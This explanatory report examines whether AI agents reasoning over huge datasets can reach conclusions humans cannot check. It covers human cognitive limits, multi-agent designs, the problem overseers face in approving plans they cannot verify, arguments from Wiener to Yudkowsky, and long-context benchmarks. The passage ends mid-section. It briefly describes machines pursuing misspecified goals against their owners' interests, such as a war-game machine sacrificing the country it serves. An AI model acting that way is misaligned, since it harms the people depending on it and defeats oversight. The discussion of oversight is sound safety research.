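# AI Agents, Very Large Data and Conclusions Beyond Human Reach

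## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as recognising images, playing games and writing text. Language models, its best-known products today, learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as search or code, with little human direction. AI systems can take in far more text, images and measurements than a person can, and they have reached some conclusions that specialists had missed. Other conclusions have passed every test although nobody can explain them, and AI systems may also have reached some that people have no way to test.

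How far this goes matters for safety because the overseer, the person or institution that must approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, may receive a plan it cannot check. The overseer must then either trust the plan or forgo it. Trusting the plan means acting on any error in it, or any aim the overseer would have rejected. An overseer who forgoes it loses whatever good it would have done, and a rival company or government may be less cautious. The question bears on catastrophic risk because one wrong approval could do irreparable damage if the plan concerns a weapon, a pathogen or the training of a more powerful AI system. Overseers may also trust a plan by default because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

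*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats a phrase from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a "tautological challenge" in relying on people to monitor systems designed to outperform people. Researchers are trying to solve this problem through scalable oversight, which means methods that let overseers judge work that exceeds their own ability or time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common ideas, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having strong systems debate each other, but adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

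### What people can take in

Reading speed is the easiest human limit to measure. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Language models take in text in units called tokens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. The average adult would need about 52 hours to read that many words without a pause, which is longer than a full working week.

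That figure is for reading with ordinary understanding. Brysbaert also reports older estimates by the reading researcher Carver: 200 words a minute for someone who wants to pass a multiple-choice test, and 138 for someone memorising the text. At those speeds the million tokens take about 62 and 90 hours. Both times may be too short, since Carver's estimate for normal reading, 300 words a minute, was well above the average that Brysbaert found. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension is no more than 800 words a minute, in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another at a fixed point. At that speed the million tokens would still take more than 15 hours.

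A reader with unlimited time would still be limited by working memory, which keeps information available for immediate use. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's review of later evidence, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), lowered the average to about four. Without rehearsal, the contents last only about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The items are "chunks", units that mean something to the person who holds them. In *George Miller’s magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*, Cowan (2015) repeats Miller's example that the letters FBICIAUSA are three items to someone who knows the FBI, the CIA and the USA, but nine to someone who doesn't. An expert can therefore hold more information in the same number of chunks.

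Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured how well people relate several things to one another, which is closer to an overseer's work. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) they asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. A fertiliser may help more in wet years, for instance, and the size of that difference may vary with the soil. The researchers chose such problems because they are hard to break into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell sharply between three variables and four, and at five the participants did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so the sample was small but practised. Halford worried that an overloaded worker may slip into a simplified version of the task, leave something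 out and decide wrongly.

People routinely get around these limits by writing things down, breaking problems into pieces and sharing the work. A hundred readers could finish the million tokens in about half an hour. But none of them would have read the whole text, and a connection between page 40 and page 2,000 would be noticed only if the readers of those pages happened to talk. Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, explains that if every part of a job must be coordinated with every other part, the effort of communication grows as n(n−1)/2, where n is the number of workers. Two workers form one pair, four form six, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500. Extra workers always help with reaping wheat, which needs no such communication, but in software the added communication can cancel out everything they contribute.

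Discussion does not guarantee that the right facts come up, either. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) used a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. The facts that everyone holds favour a wrong answer, and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. In one task, four people choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a bridge leads to one refuge, that a tunnel leads to another, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a third, on a hill. Only one person knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold the clues that rule out the tunnel. The group must pool all this to see that the hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. Across three such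 tasks, people who had all the facts chose correctly 60.4% of the time. When the facts were split up, 12.5% were right before discussion and 38.5% after it. The result fits a much older pattern. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups spent substantially more of their discussion on facts they had in common than on facts only one member knew.

### Three ways of using more data

An AI system can use a large body of data to answer a question in three ways. The most basic is training. Developers show a model an enormous number of examples and gradually adjust its internal numerical settings to improve its predictions. The trained model stores patterns across those settings, but it generally cannot look up the document a pattern came from. Someone who read eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for forty years would read about 1.5 billion tokens. The training sets of large language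 models are many times larger.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a language model can take in at once. It holds the actual material of the task, such as contracts or laboratory notes. The model can relate any passage in the window to any other through a mechanism called attention. In mid-2025 the AI developer Anthropic described a research system with a window of 200,000 tokens, which would take a person ten and a half hours to read. Some models now accept a million tokens or more.

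When the material exceeds any context window, developers split it among many agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the usual arrangement, in which a lead agent draws up a plan, saves it to a separate memory in case its context window overflows, and creates subagents. Each subagent searches in its own context window and sends back a condensed result. On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, while the single agent, searching step by step, failed. The system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also found it a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which is close to the limit that Brooks described for people.

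Agents can get around this by keeping their notes in a common store and consulting it constantly, which human teams are too slow to do fully. A thousand agents need only a thousand connections to a shared database, compared with about half a million to connect every pair of agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of this size, running an early version of an Anthropic model, reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step.

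That is a favourable case, because a computer can catch a bad step before other agents build on it. The hidden-profile tasks have no such check, and the AI groups did badly on them. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, Li and colleagues found that groups answered 30.1% correctly when the facts were split among several agents, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once another agent had disclosed it, but they rarely drew out what the others had not yet mentioned. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, and a simple set of rules for the exchange improved the results substantially. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is nonetheless sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

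### Four senses of "out of reach"

A conclusion can be beyond human reach in different ways, and an overseer's options depend on which one applies. The four terms below are a working scheme original to this report.

A conclusion is *out of reach by cost* when people could do the work, but it would take too long or cost too much. For example, anyone who can read could search ten years of a family's bank statements for a purchase that a shop charged twice, but few would spend that much time on it. The list of board members is another example.

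A conclusion is *out of reach by discovery* when people did not find it but can follow it once someone shows it to them. For example, many people could look at the word "carthorse" for an hour without noticing that it is an anagram of "orchestra", though checking that the letters match takes only a few seconds.

A conclusion is *out of reach by understanding* when people can confirm that it is right but cannot understand why. For example, if a navigation app keeps recommending an odd detour, a commuter can time both routes for a month, find that the detour is faster, and still not know why.

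Last, a conclusion is *out of reach by checking* when people can neither follow it nor confirm it. For example, a mechanic tells a car owner that a part is about to fail, and replaces it. The owner doesn't understand the diagnosis, and once the mechanic scraps the old part, nobody can find out whether it would have failed.

These all depend on who is considering the conclusion, and when. A second mechanic could have inspected the part while it was still in the car. An explanation may turn up years after a result, as often happens in medicine. Conclusions can also move out of reach, which is the more pressing worry for overseers, because a check that is possible but slow is useless if the decision is due tomorrow. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect this to happen first in AI development. In their view, the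 volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before its content exceeds what experts can understand, and approval without comprehension is meaningless.

### Checking and finding

Judging an answer often takes far less skill than producing it, so overseers can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The simplest method is to divide by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first that works is 83, on the twenty-third attempt. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number being factored can make the list of primes to try about six times as long, but it makes the multiplication only slightly longer. Someone who could never have found the factors can therefore confirm them, whether or not the source of the answer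 is honest.

Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, maintains that this holds beyond arithmetic for academic research, including research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A member of his audience gave the example of digital signing keys, which are very hard to generate but which everyone can verify. There are clear exceptions. Anyone can write a computer program that stops, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop. *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises a more practical exception, conceptual research, which no experiment or score can settle. The remaining test, "humans think about it", is comparatively weak. Leike's claim is most convincing for work that ends in a measurement someone else can repeat.

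Plans often fall outside that class. Engineers who propose to dam a valley can have colleagues check the load on the concrete before anyone pours it. But it will take years to see whether the fishery downstream survives, and by then nobody can put the valley back as it was. Even then, people will argue about what would have happened without the dam. The overseer has to decide at the start, based only on the reasoning for the plan, and an overseer who can't follow that reasoning has no simple check like the single multiplication. A small trial helps where the plan allows one, but some plans work only at full scale, and in others the first mistake does the serious harm. Bodkin and colleagues describe such a case inside AI companies, where a flaw in AI-produced research gets into a newly trained model. Removing it is expensive because the developer must train the model again, and the developer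 may never detect it.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, for computer code, a position between trusting a plan completely and forgoing it. People would stop reviewing every change that an AI system makes and would instead judge the decisions and contracts behind the changes. A contract states what a piece of software must do. These decisions and contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the changes, and a machine can test each change against them. People would also keep the authority to decide, even where an agent predicts the consequences better than any engineer. The paper labels this proposal as opinion. It depends on someone being able to write down beforehand everything that matters about the result. That is realistic for a payroll program, but for a military campaign or the training of a new AI system, the requirement most likely to be missing from the contract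 is one that nobody thought of until the plan had gone wrong.

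## Arguments for and against conclusions that humans cannot reach

The worry that a machine will pursue a goal its owner forgot to qualify is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener attributed much of the danger to the difference in speed between machines and people.

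### Machines that outrun their overseers

Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he saw no guarantee that they will do so before the machine has finished its task, or "even within any given number of years or generations". Criticism that comes after the task is finished is useless, like braking after the car has hit a wall. The argument applies even to machines that are not cleverer than people in general. Wiener's example was the checkers programs of his day, which used past games to adjust the weight they gave to factors such as the mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers.

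An off switch helps only if the overseer knows when to use it. Wiener compared lacking this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles may work well but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered much higher speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an emulation, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, at 10,000 times normal speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage, in which the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it completes a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. This is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is roughly 900 years. Bostrom also writes that a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed could watch a dropped teacup fall for several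 hours. That is an overestimate for a fall of one metre, which takes 0.45 seconds and would seem to last 75 minutes.

A person with more time could have found anything this emulation finds, so speed alone puts a conclusion out of human reach only in the sense that a person would take too long to find it. If the deadline is tight enough, people can't check it in time either.

Overseers can often make the machine wait. A bank can hold a large transfer overnight, and a laboratory can refuse to start an experiment until somebody has read the protocol. Waiting is a poor remedy when a rival will not wait, as in "push-button war", Wiener's gravest case. Nobody can train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. How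 much time people will have depends on the kind of decision, so nobody can use the argument from speed to settle it in advance.

### More minds and better minds

Collective superintelligence, one of two other forms Bostrom described, consists of many smaller intellects. By his definition, quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, it excels at problems that divide into parts, which its members can solve in parallel and verify independently. People can usually check these parts too, so a collective would mainly add conclusions that people could reach in principle but that would take them too much time or work.

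Adding more agents also helps less than making each one faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. In the discussion below the guide, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. These are informal estimates, but either explanation would give reason to doubt that a million ordinary agents could do a million times the work.

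EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Only this form of superintelligence would reach conclusions that people could not reach with any amount of time or staff. Bostrom supports the idea mainly by analogy, saying that such a system would surpass people in intelligence as people surpass other animals. He also cites hardware advantages, such as components ten million times faster than neurons, but these are better evidence for speed than for quality. The guide also reports his view that each form could eventually produce the others, so a system that was at first merely fast might later produce a quality superintelligence.

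### Limits of the human mind

The analogy with animals works only if human understanding has limits of the same sort. Colin McGinn argued that it does in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if minds of that type cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, though electrons exist. McGinn also imagined a mind that forms ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that something about the physical world needs explaining, but it could never find the explanation because it could not form the idea of an atom. Similarly, he thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans cannot form the concepts needed to understand it.

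The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly divides questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) gives the example of rats, which never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Chomsky considers it a truism that some questions are mysteries to humans. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he sees no reason why mental abilities should be different.

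It is hard, though, to give a convincing example of a permanent human mystery. McGinn concedes that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Physics also offers a case in which a lack of understanding did little harm. In Isaac Newton's theory, bodies attract one another across empty space, which his leading contemporaries thought absurd. Newton agreed, so by his own standard gravity was beyond understanding, but the theory accounted for the motions of the planets and the tides, and physicists kept it. Chomsky's earlier article *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) describes this as a lowering of ambitions, with scientists giving up on an intelligible world and settling for intelligible theories.

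In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply to McGinn by distinguishing being unable to produce a true theory from being unable to grasp one intuitively. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once. Most people cannot grasp this intuitively, yet physicists can use the theory's equations to describe particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, a feeling of bewilderment, bears only on intuitive grasp. They do not claim to have shown that every true theory is within human reach.

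An overseer's options depend on this distinction. When intuition fails but the theory is available, people can still test the theory. Even if a machine used a theory that no person could state, people could compare its predictions with events. People who cannot understand an explanation because of McGinn's kind of closure can therefore still check the conclusion, unless there is no result they can observe in time.

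### Running any program by hand

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with animals. He holds that people can in principle understand any explanation, and that tools can make up for limited memory or speed. Chomsky, who disagrees, cites Deutsch's view that progress has been potentially "unbounded" since the Enlightenment, when scientists began to search for the best explanations.

A result from the theory of computation seems to support Deutsch. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out every computation that any computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so a person could, in principle, produce by hand any output that a program can.

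Turing's result implies that a person with enough time and paper could reach any computable conclusion, but not that the person would understand it. The time and paper needed can also be far more than anyone has. A language model with 100 billion internal settings performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token it writes. Someone who did one of these a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token, and would still not know why the model produced it.

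Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so it goes further. It is compatible with Wiener's, since people might be able to understand everything eventually and still fail to understand a particular plan before they have to approve it. The claim is also of little help when a conclusion has no compact explanation. If a forecast depends on ten thousand weak patterns, a person may understand each of them and still be unable to see how they combine to produce the forecast.

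### How far a few observations go

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) shifts the argument from thinking to data, and claims that a better reasoner needs less of it. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a coded sequence, sending one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, each second. After about seven weeks people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of another world. They have ten years to study it before the next one arrives, and they work out much of that world's physics from the first few pictures. Humanity thinks so much faster than the senders that it eventually outwits them. By then, three days have passed for the senders since the first conversation, and half a billion years for humanity.

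Yudkowsky argues that even Albert Einstein used his data very inefficiently. In theory, one extra bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits could be enough to pick out one hypothesis among a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

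titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that the apple does not provide the right bits. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The video would also fit many other theories. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Both are simpler, given only the video, than a gigantic unseen mass below the picture. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal had also played a trick on readers by inviting them to deduce relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass. Both came from computer animations, and the software behind them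 included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

A small puzzle shows the same ambiguity without any physics. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. For six points it is 31, although anyone who had only the first five numbers would reasonably predict 32. A cleverer reasoner could list more rules that fit those five numbers, but would still need either the sixth number or a description of where the numbers came from to choose among them.

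Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says that the machine would consider the right theory, while titotal says that it could not single that theory out. But titotal accepts that an AI system with the same experimental results could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did. If so, Yudkowsky's argument supports conclusions that are out of reach by discovery, meaning that the evidence already exists but nobody has put it together. Only trials can show how many such conclusions there are. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trial of whether an AI system can independently rediscover a known scientific breakthrough. Independence will be hard to ensure, because most language models were trained on text about the famous breakthroughs.

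### Limits that bind every reasoner

Some things are beyond humans only because they are beyond any mind. Vlerick and Boudry mention events outside the visible universe and processes that involve real chance, whose outcomes even a godlike mind could not predict with certainty.

Chaos is a third limit on prediction, and it applies even where nothing is random. One example is a procedure that starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.314159, it gives 0.14159, then 0.4159, and so on. Each step removes one decimal place, so someone who has measured the starting number to six places can partly predict the first five results but not the sixth. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only three steps. Weather is similar, though less regular, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make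 the forecast useless.

More intelligence does not remove the limit on predicting chaotic processes, although better instruments extend it slightly. An AI system that offers an exact long-range prediction of such a process is therefore probably wrong. Averages are often still predictable, so people can know a region's climate without knowing its weather on a given day next year. Weather forecasters may still be well short of the limit, and only comparing their forecasts with actual storms can show how far.

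### What large samples add

Yudkowsky's limit also implies that some truths need a great deal of data, whoever is reasoning. Suppose half of a population takes a drug that cuts the yearly risk of death from 1.1% to 0.9%. This would save 2,000 lives a year for every million people who took it. Yet the correlation between taking the drug and dying is only about −0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The number of people a researcher must observe to detect a correlation of size *r* is roughly

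n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no relation, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 87 people, one of 0.1 about 785, and one of 0.01 about 78,500.

Nobody notices a correlation of 0.01 between taking a drug and dying from personal experience. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, would need almost sixteen years to see enough patients to detect it, and would have to keep count of who took the drug and who died. A brilliant reasoner with a small sample would not detect it either. For two quantities that follow the usual bell curve, each observation supplies on average about 0.00007 of a bit of evidence that a correlation of this size exists, so a hundred observations supply almost nothing. The reasoner would need other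 knowledge, such as how the drug works in the body.

Large databases therefore contain real relations that people missed. Searching them also produces false ones, because a system usually tests many ideas. With 1,415 measurements for each patient, there are about a million pairs to test. If no two measurements were related, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still give about 50,000 false findings.

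Now suppose that 1,000 of the million pairs have a true correlation of 0.01, and that the sample has 78,500 people. The search finds 800 of the true relations, buried among almost 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its findings are real. Researchers can retest whatever passes on new samples of the same size:

| Stage | True relations that pass | False findings that pass |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 800 | 49,950 |
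| Second sample | 640 | about 2,500 |
| Third sample | 512 | about 125 |

They can also set a stricter threshold at the start. If they divide the 5% by a million, most searches should produce no false findings. But with the same 78,500 people, they would then find only about 4 of the 1,000 true relations, and finding 80% of them again would take nearly 400,000 people.

If a relation keeps passing tests on new samples, people can confirm it before anyone knows its cause, so at worst it is beyond their understanding. Without new samples, an overseer who receives the first list cannot tell the 800 from the rest.

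Retesting removes only errors due to chance. If doctors give the drug mainly to healthier patients, it will seem to save lives in all three samples even if it does nothing, and a larger sample will only make the false conclusion look more certain. The best remedy is to decide at random who gets the drug, but nobody can randomly assign a war or a dam that an engineer will build only once.

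## How well language models reason over very long inputs

A statistical program finds such weak relations by counting records, but a language model given the same records as text has to relate them through attention. Even at 100 tokens a patient, the 78,500 records in the drug example would come to almost eight million tokens. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) lists context windows of a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 256,000 for Kimi-K2.6. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of a million for newer models too, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These figures are the most a model accepts, which can be far more than it uses well.

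### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes three more lists from each token's list. The *query* represents the kind of information that would help with the token, the *key* represents the kind of information the token offers, and the *value* is the information itself. In "The tenant broke the lease because it was unfair", the query of "it" should match the key of "lease" better than the key of "tenant". The model learns how to compute these lists during training.

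To update a token, the model compares its query *q* with the key *kⱼ* of each token *j* that it can look at. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The division keeps the scores from growing merely because the lists are long. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%:

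wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here *e* is about 2.718 and *n* is the number of tokens. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, and uses the sum to update the token's list. If "lease" has most of the weight, the new list for "it" will mostly carry information about the lease.

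A standard left-to-right language model compares each token with itself and every token before it. That makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for n tokens, or about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. An input a hundred times as long therefore takes about ten thousand times as many comparisons. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, describes this growth as the core difficulty in extending context windows, which held only 1,024 tokens in OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

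### Dilution and decoys

Length also affects the weights. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026 and e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight among 10,000 tokens is

22,026 / (22,026 + 9,999) ≈ 69%

Among a million tokens, the matching token gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 999,999), or about 2%, of the attention weight. The match is as good as before, but nearly all the weight now goes to irrelevant tokens.

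Real models can counter this. When the input grows a hundredfold, the relevant token's score has to rise by only 4.6, to about 14.6, for the token to regain its 69% of the weight. Training on long inputs can teach a model to make such sharper distinctions. Models also run many attention calculations side by side in each layer, so one can pick out names while another picks out dates. Some models also limit how many tokens each token attends to. *CypherTurn* (2026) reports that the computation needed for one such method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, grows almost in proportion to length. If a model kept only the 2,000 most promising tokens, the relevant one in the example would get about 92% of the weight if it was among them and none if it wasn't, however long the input.

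Sharper scores help less when other tokens resemble the relevant one. Suppose eight decoys among the million tokens also score 14.6. The relevant token and the eight decoys then each get about 11% of the weight, and the model needs another step to tell them apart.

Where information appears in the input can matter too. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which Qin and colleagues cite, found that early models did worse when the critical information was in the middle. Newer models find single facts so reliably that the problem has probably become smaller, at least for that task.

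### Finding, combining and following

Questions about a long input can require different kinds of work. If the input is a year of a company's emails, finding the message that contains the door code takes one fact. Counting the different customers who complained means combining many facts. To find out who approved the supplier of the part that failed in the recalled product, a model has to follow a chain, because it needs each answer to look for the next.

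Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks that separate the first two kinds fairly well. In RULER, 8 of the 13 tasks require the model to find facts that the testers planted in the text. OOLONG-synth requires it to compute totals and make comparisons over many short records. As the inputs grew from 10,000 tokens to 320,000, the model's RULER score stayed near 95%, but its OOLONG-synth score fell from 72% to 48%. The OOLONG-synth percentages are rough because each length had only 30 questions.

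*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens. For finding, the model had to pick the right one of eight similar items in a long conversation. For combining, the test was OOLONG-synth. For chains, the model received a long list of links in a network and had to work out, for instance, which points lay a certain number of steps from a starting point. The table gives the average score, out of 100, on these three basic tasks. Longer ranges count for more, and about half of the score in the last column comes from the range between 512,000 and a million tokens.

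| Model | Lengths up to 128,000 tokens | Lengths up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.3 | 43.3 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on the shorter inputs but differ by 20 points when the longer ones are included. Finding items was among the abilities that declined most, with GPT-5.2 falling from 88 to 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85 to 50. The eight similar items act as decoys for one another, so these declines don't necessarily contradict the RULER result. Truncation also contributed to some of the declines. When an input exceeded a model's context window, the researchers cut out the middle, so Kimi-K2.6 never received the longest inputs in full.

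Huang and colleagues also tested more realistic tasks, such as answering questions about large bodies of code, and results on the basic tasks did not directly predict results on these. On inputs up to 128,000 tokens, Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th of 26 on the basic tasks but 6th on the realistic ones, while GPT-5.2 dropped from 3rd to 12th.

### How much decoys matter

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, studied decoys directly. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random words (roughly 128,000 tokens) and asked them to find the only run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. A person comparing each word with the next, at one comparison a second, could find it in about seven hours, and a simple program could find it almost instantly. Other versions of the list also included eight decoys, each a run of five words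 that would be in alphabetical order if two neighbouring words in the middle were swapped.

| Version of the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys close to the right run | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest run, without decoys | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The decoys were equally deceptive in both arrangements, so the models must have been able to tell them from the right answer. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of near-sorted runs stands out, so the model can go straight to it and examine it closely. With scattered decoys, the model would have to examine nine separate places that closely.

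Part of the collapse comes from the test's output limit. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, and running out was the main cause of failure. Such limits can be misleading. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), one small model solved 0.08% of a set of maths problems when it could write 8 tokens and 93% when it could write 1,024. When GPT-5.4 could write 128,000 tokens, it found the run without decoys 92% of the time, up from 62%. But it did substantially worse on the harder versions at every limit that Jain and Velingker tried. It also succeeded only 10% of the time when they used shorter words, which let them fit 60,000 words into the same number of input tokens. The number of places to search can therefore matter more than the number of input tokens.

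Scattered decoys lowered scores much less in real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. The near-zero scores are therefore better evidence of how badly a model can fail than of how often it will fail.

### Evidence in natural documents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WildTrace*, wrote 481 questions about 214 existing documents, such as technical incident reports and little-known novels, without planting any facts in them. They checked that no single passage was enough to answer a question, and rejected questions that models could answer without the document. Each system received the whole document and no hint about where to look.

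One question asks for a comparison of two episodes in a novel of about 950,000 tokens, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. In both episodes, missing letters or documents make an innocent character look guilty. The evidence for the first is about 9% of the way through the book, and for the second about 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% for explaining that someone had deliberately intercepted the first character's letters and that a marriage certificate and some misdirected letters cleared the second character. GPT-5.1 scored 46%, recovering parts of the first story but missing most of the second.

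Across all questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 18 systems with 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6% and GPT-5.5 with 71.0%. The leading systems' scores declined gradually as documents grew. The kind of reasoning required mattered at least as much as document length. On average, the 18 systems scored 70% when several clues pointed to the same answer, about 54% on chains, and 49% on questions about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Three other models graded the answers against lists of the points a full answer needed. They did not see the documents, so a score of 75% is less exact than the same score on a test with single right answers.

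Qin and colleagues tried to separate the sources of difficulty. They collected 6,550 questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and gave them to four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each question they recorded how much of the text was evidence, how many dependent steps led to the answer, and how widely the evidence was scattered. They defined this last property, dispersion, as

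dispersion = irrelevant tokens between the first and last evidence / all irrelevant tokens

If a 100,000-token text contains two 500-token passages of evidence with 49,000 tokens between them, its dispersion is 49,000 / 99,000, or about 0.49.

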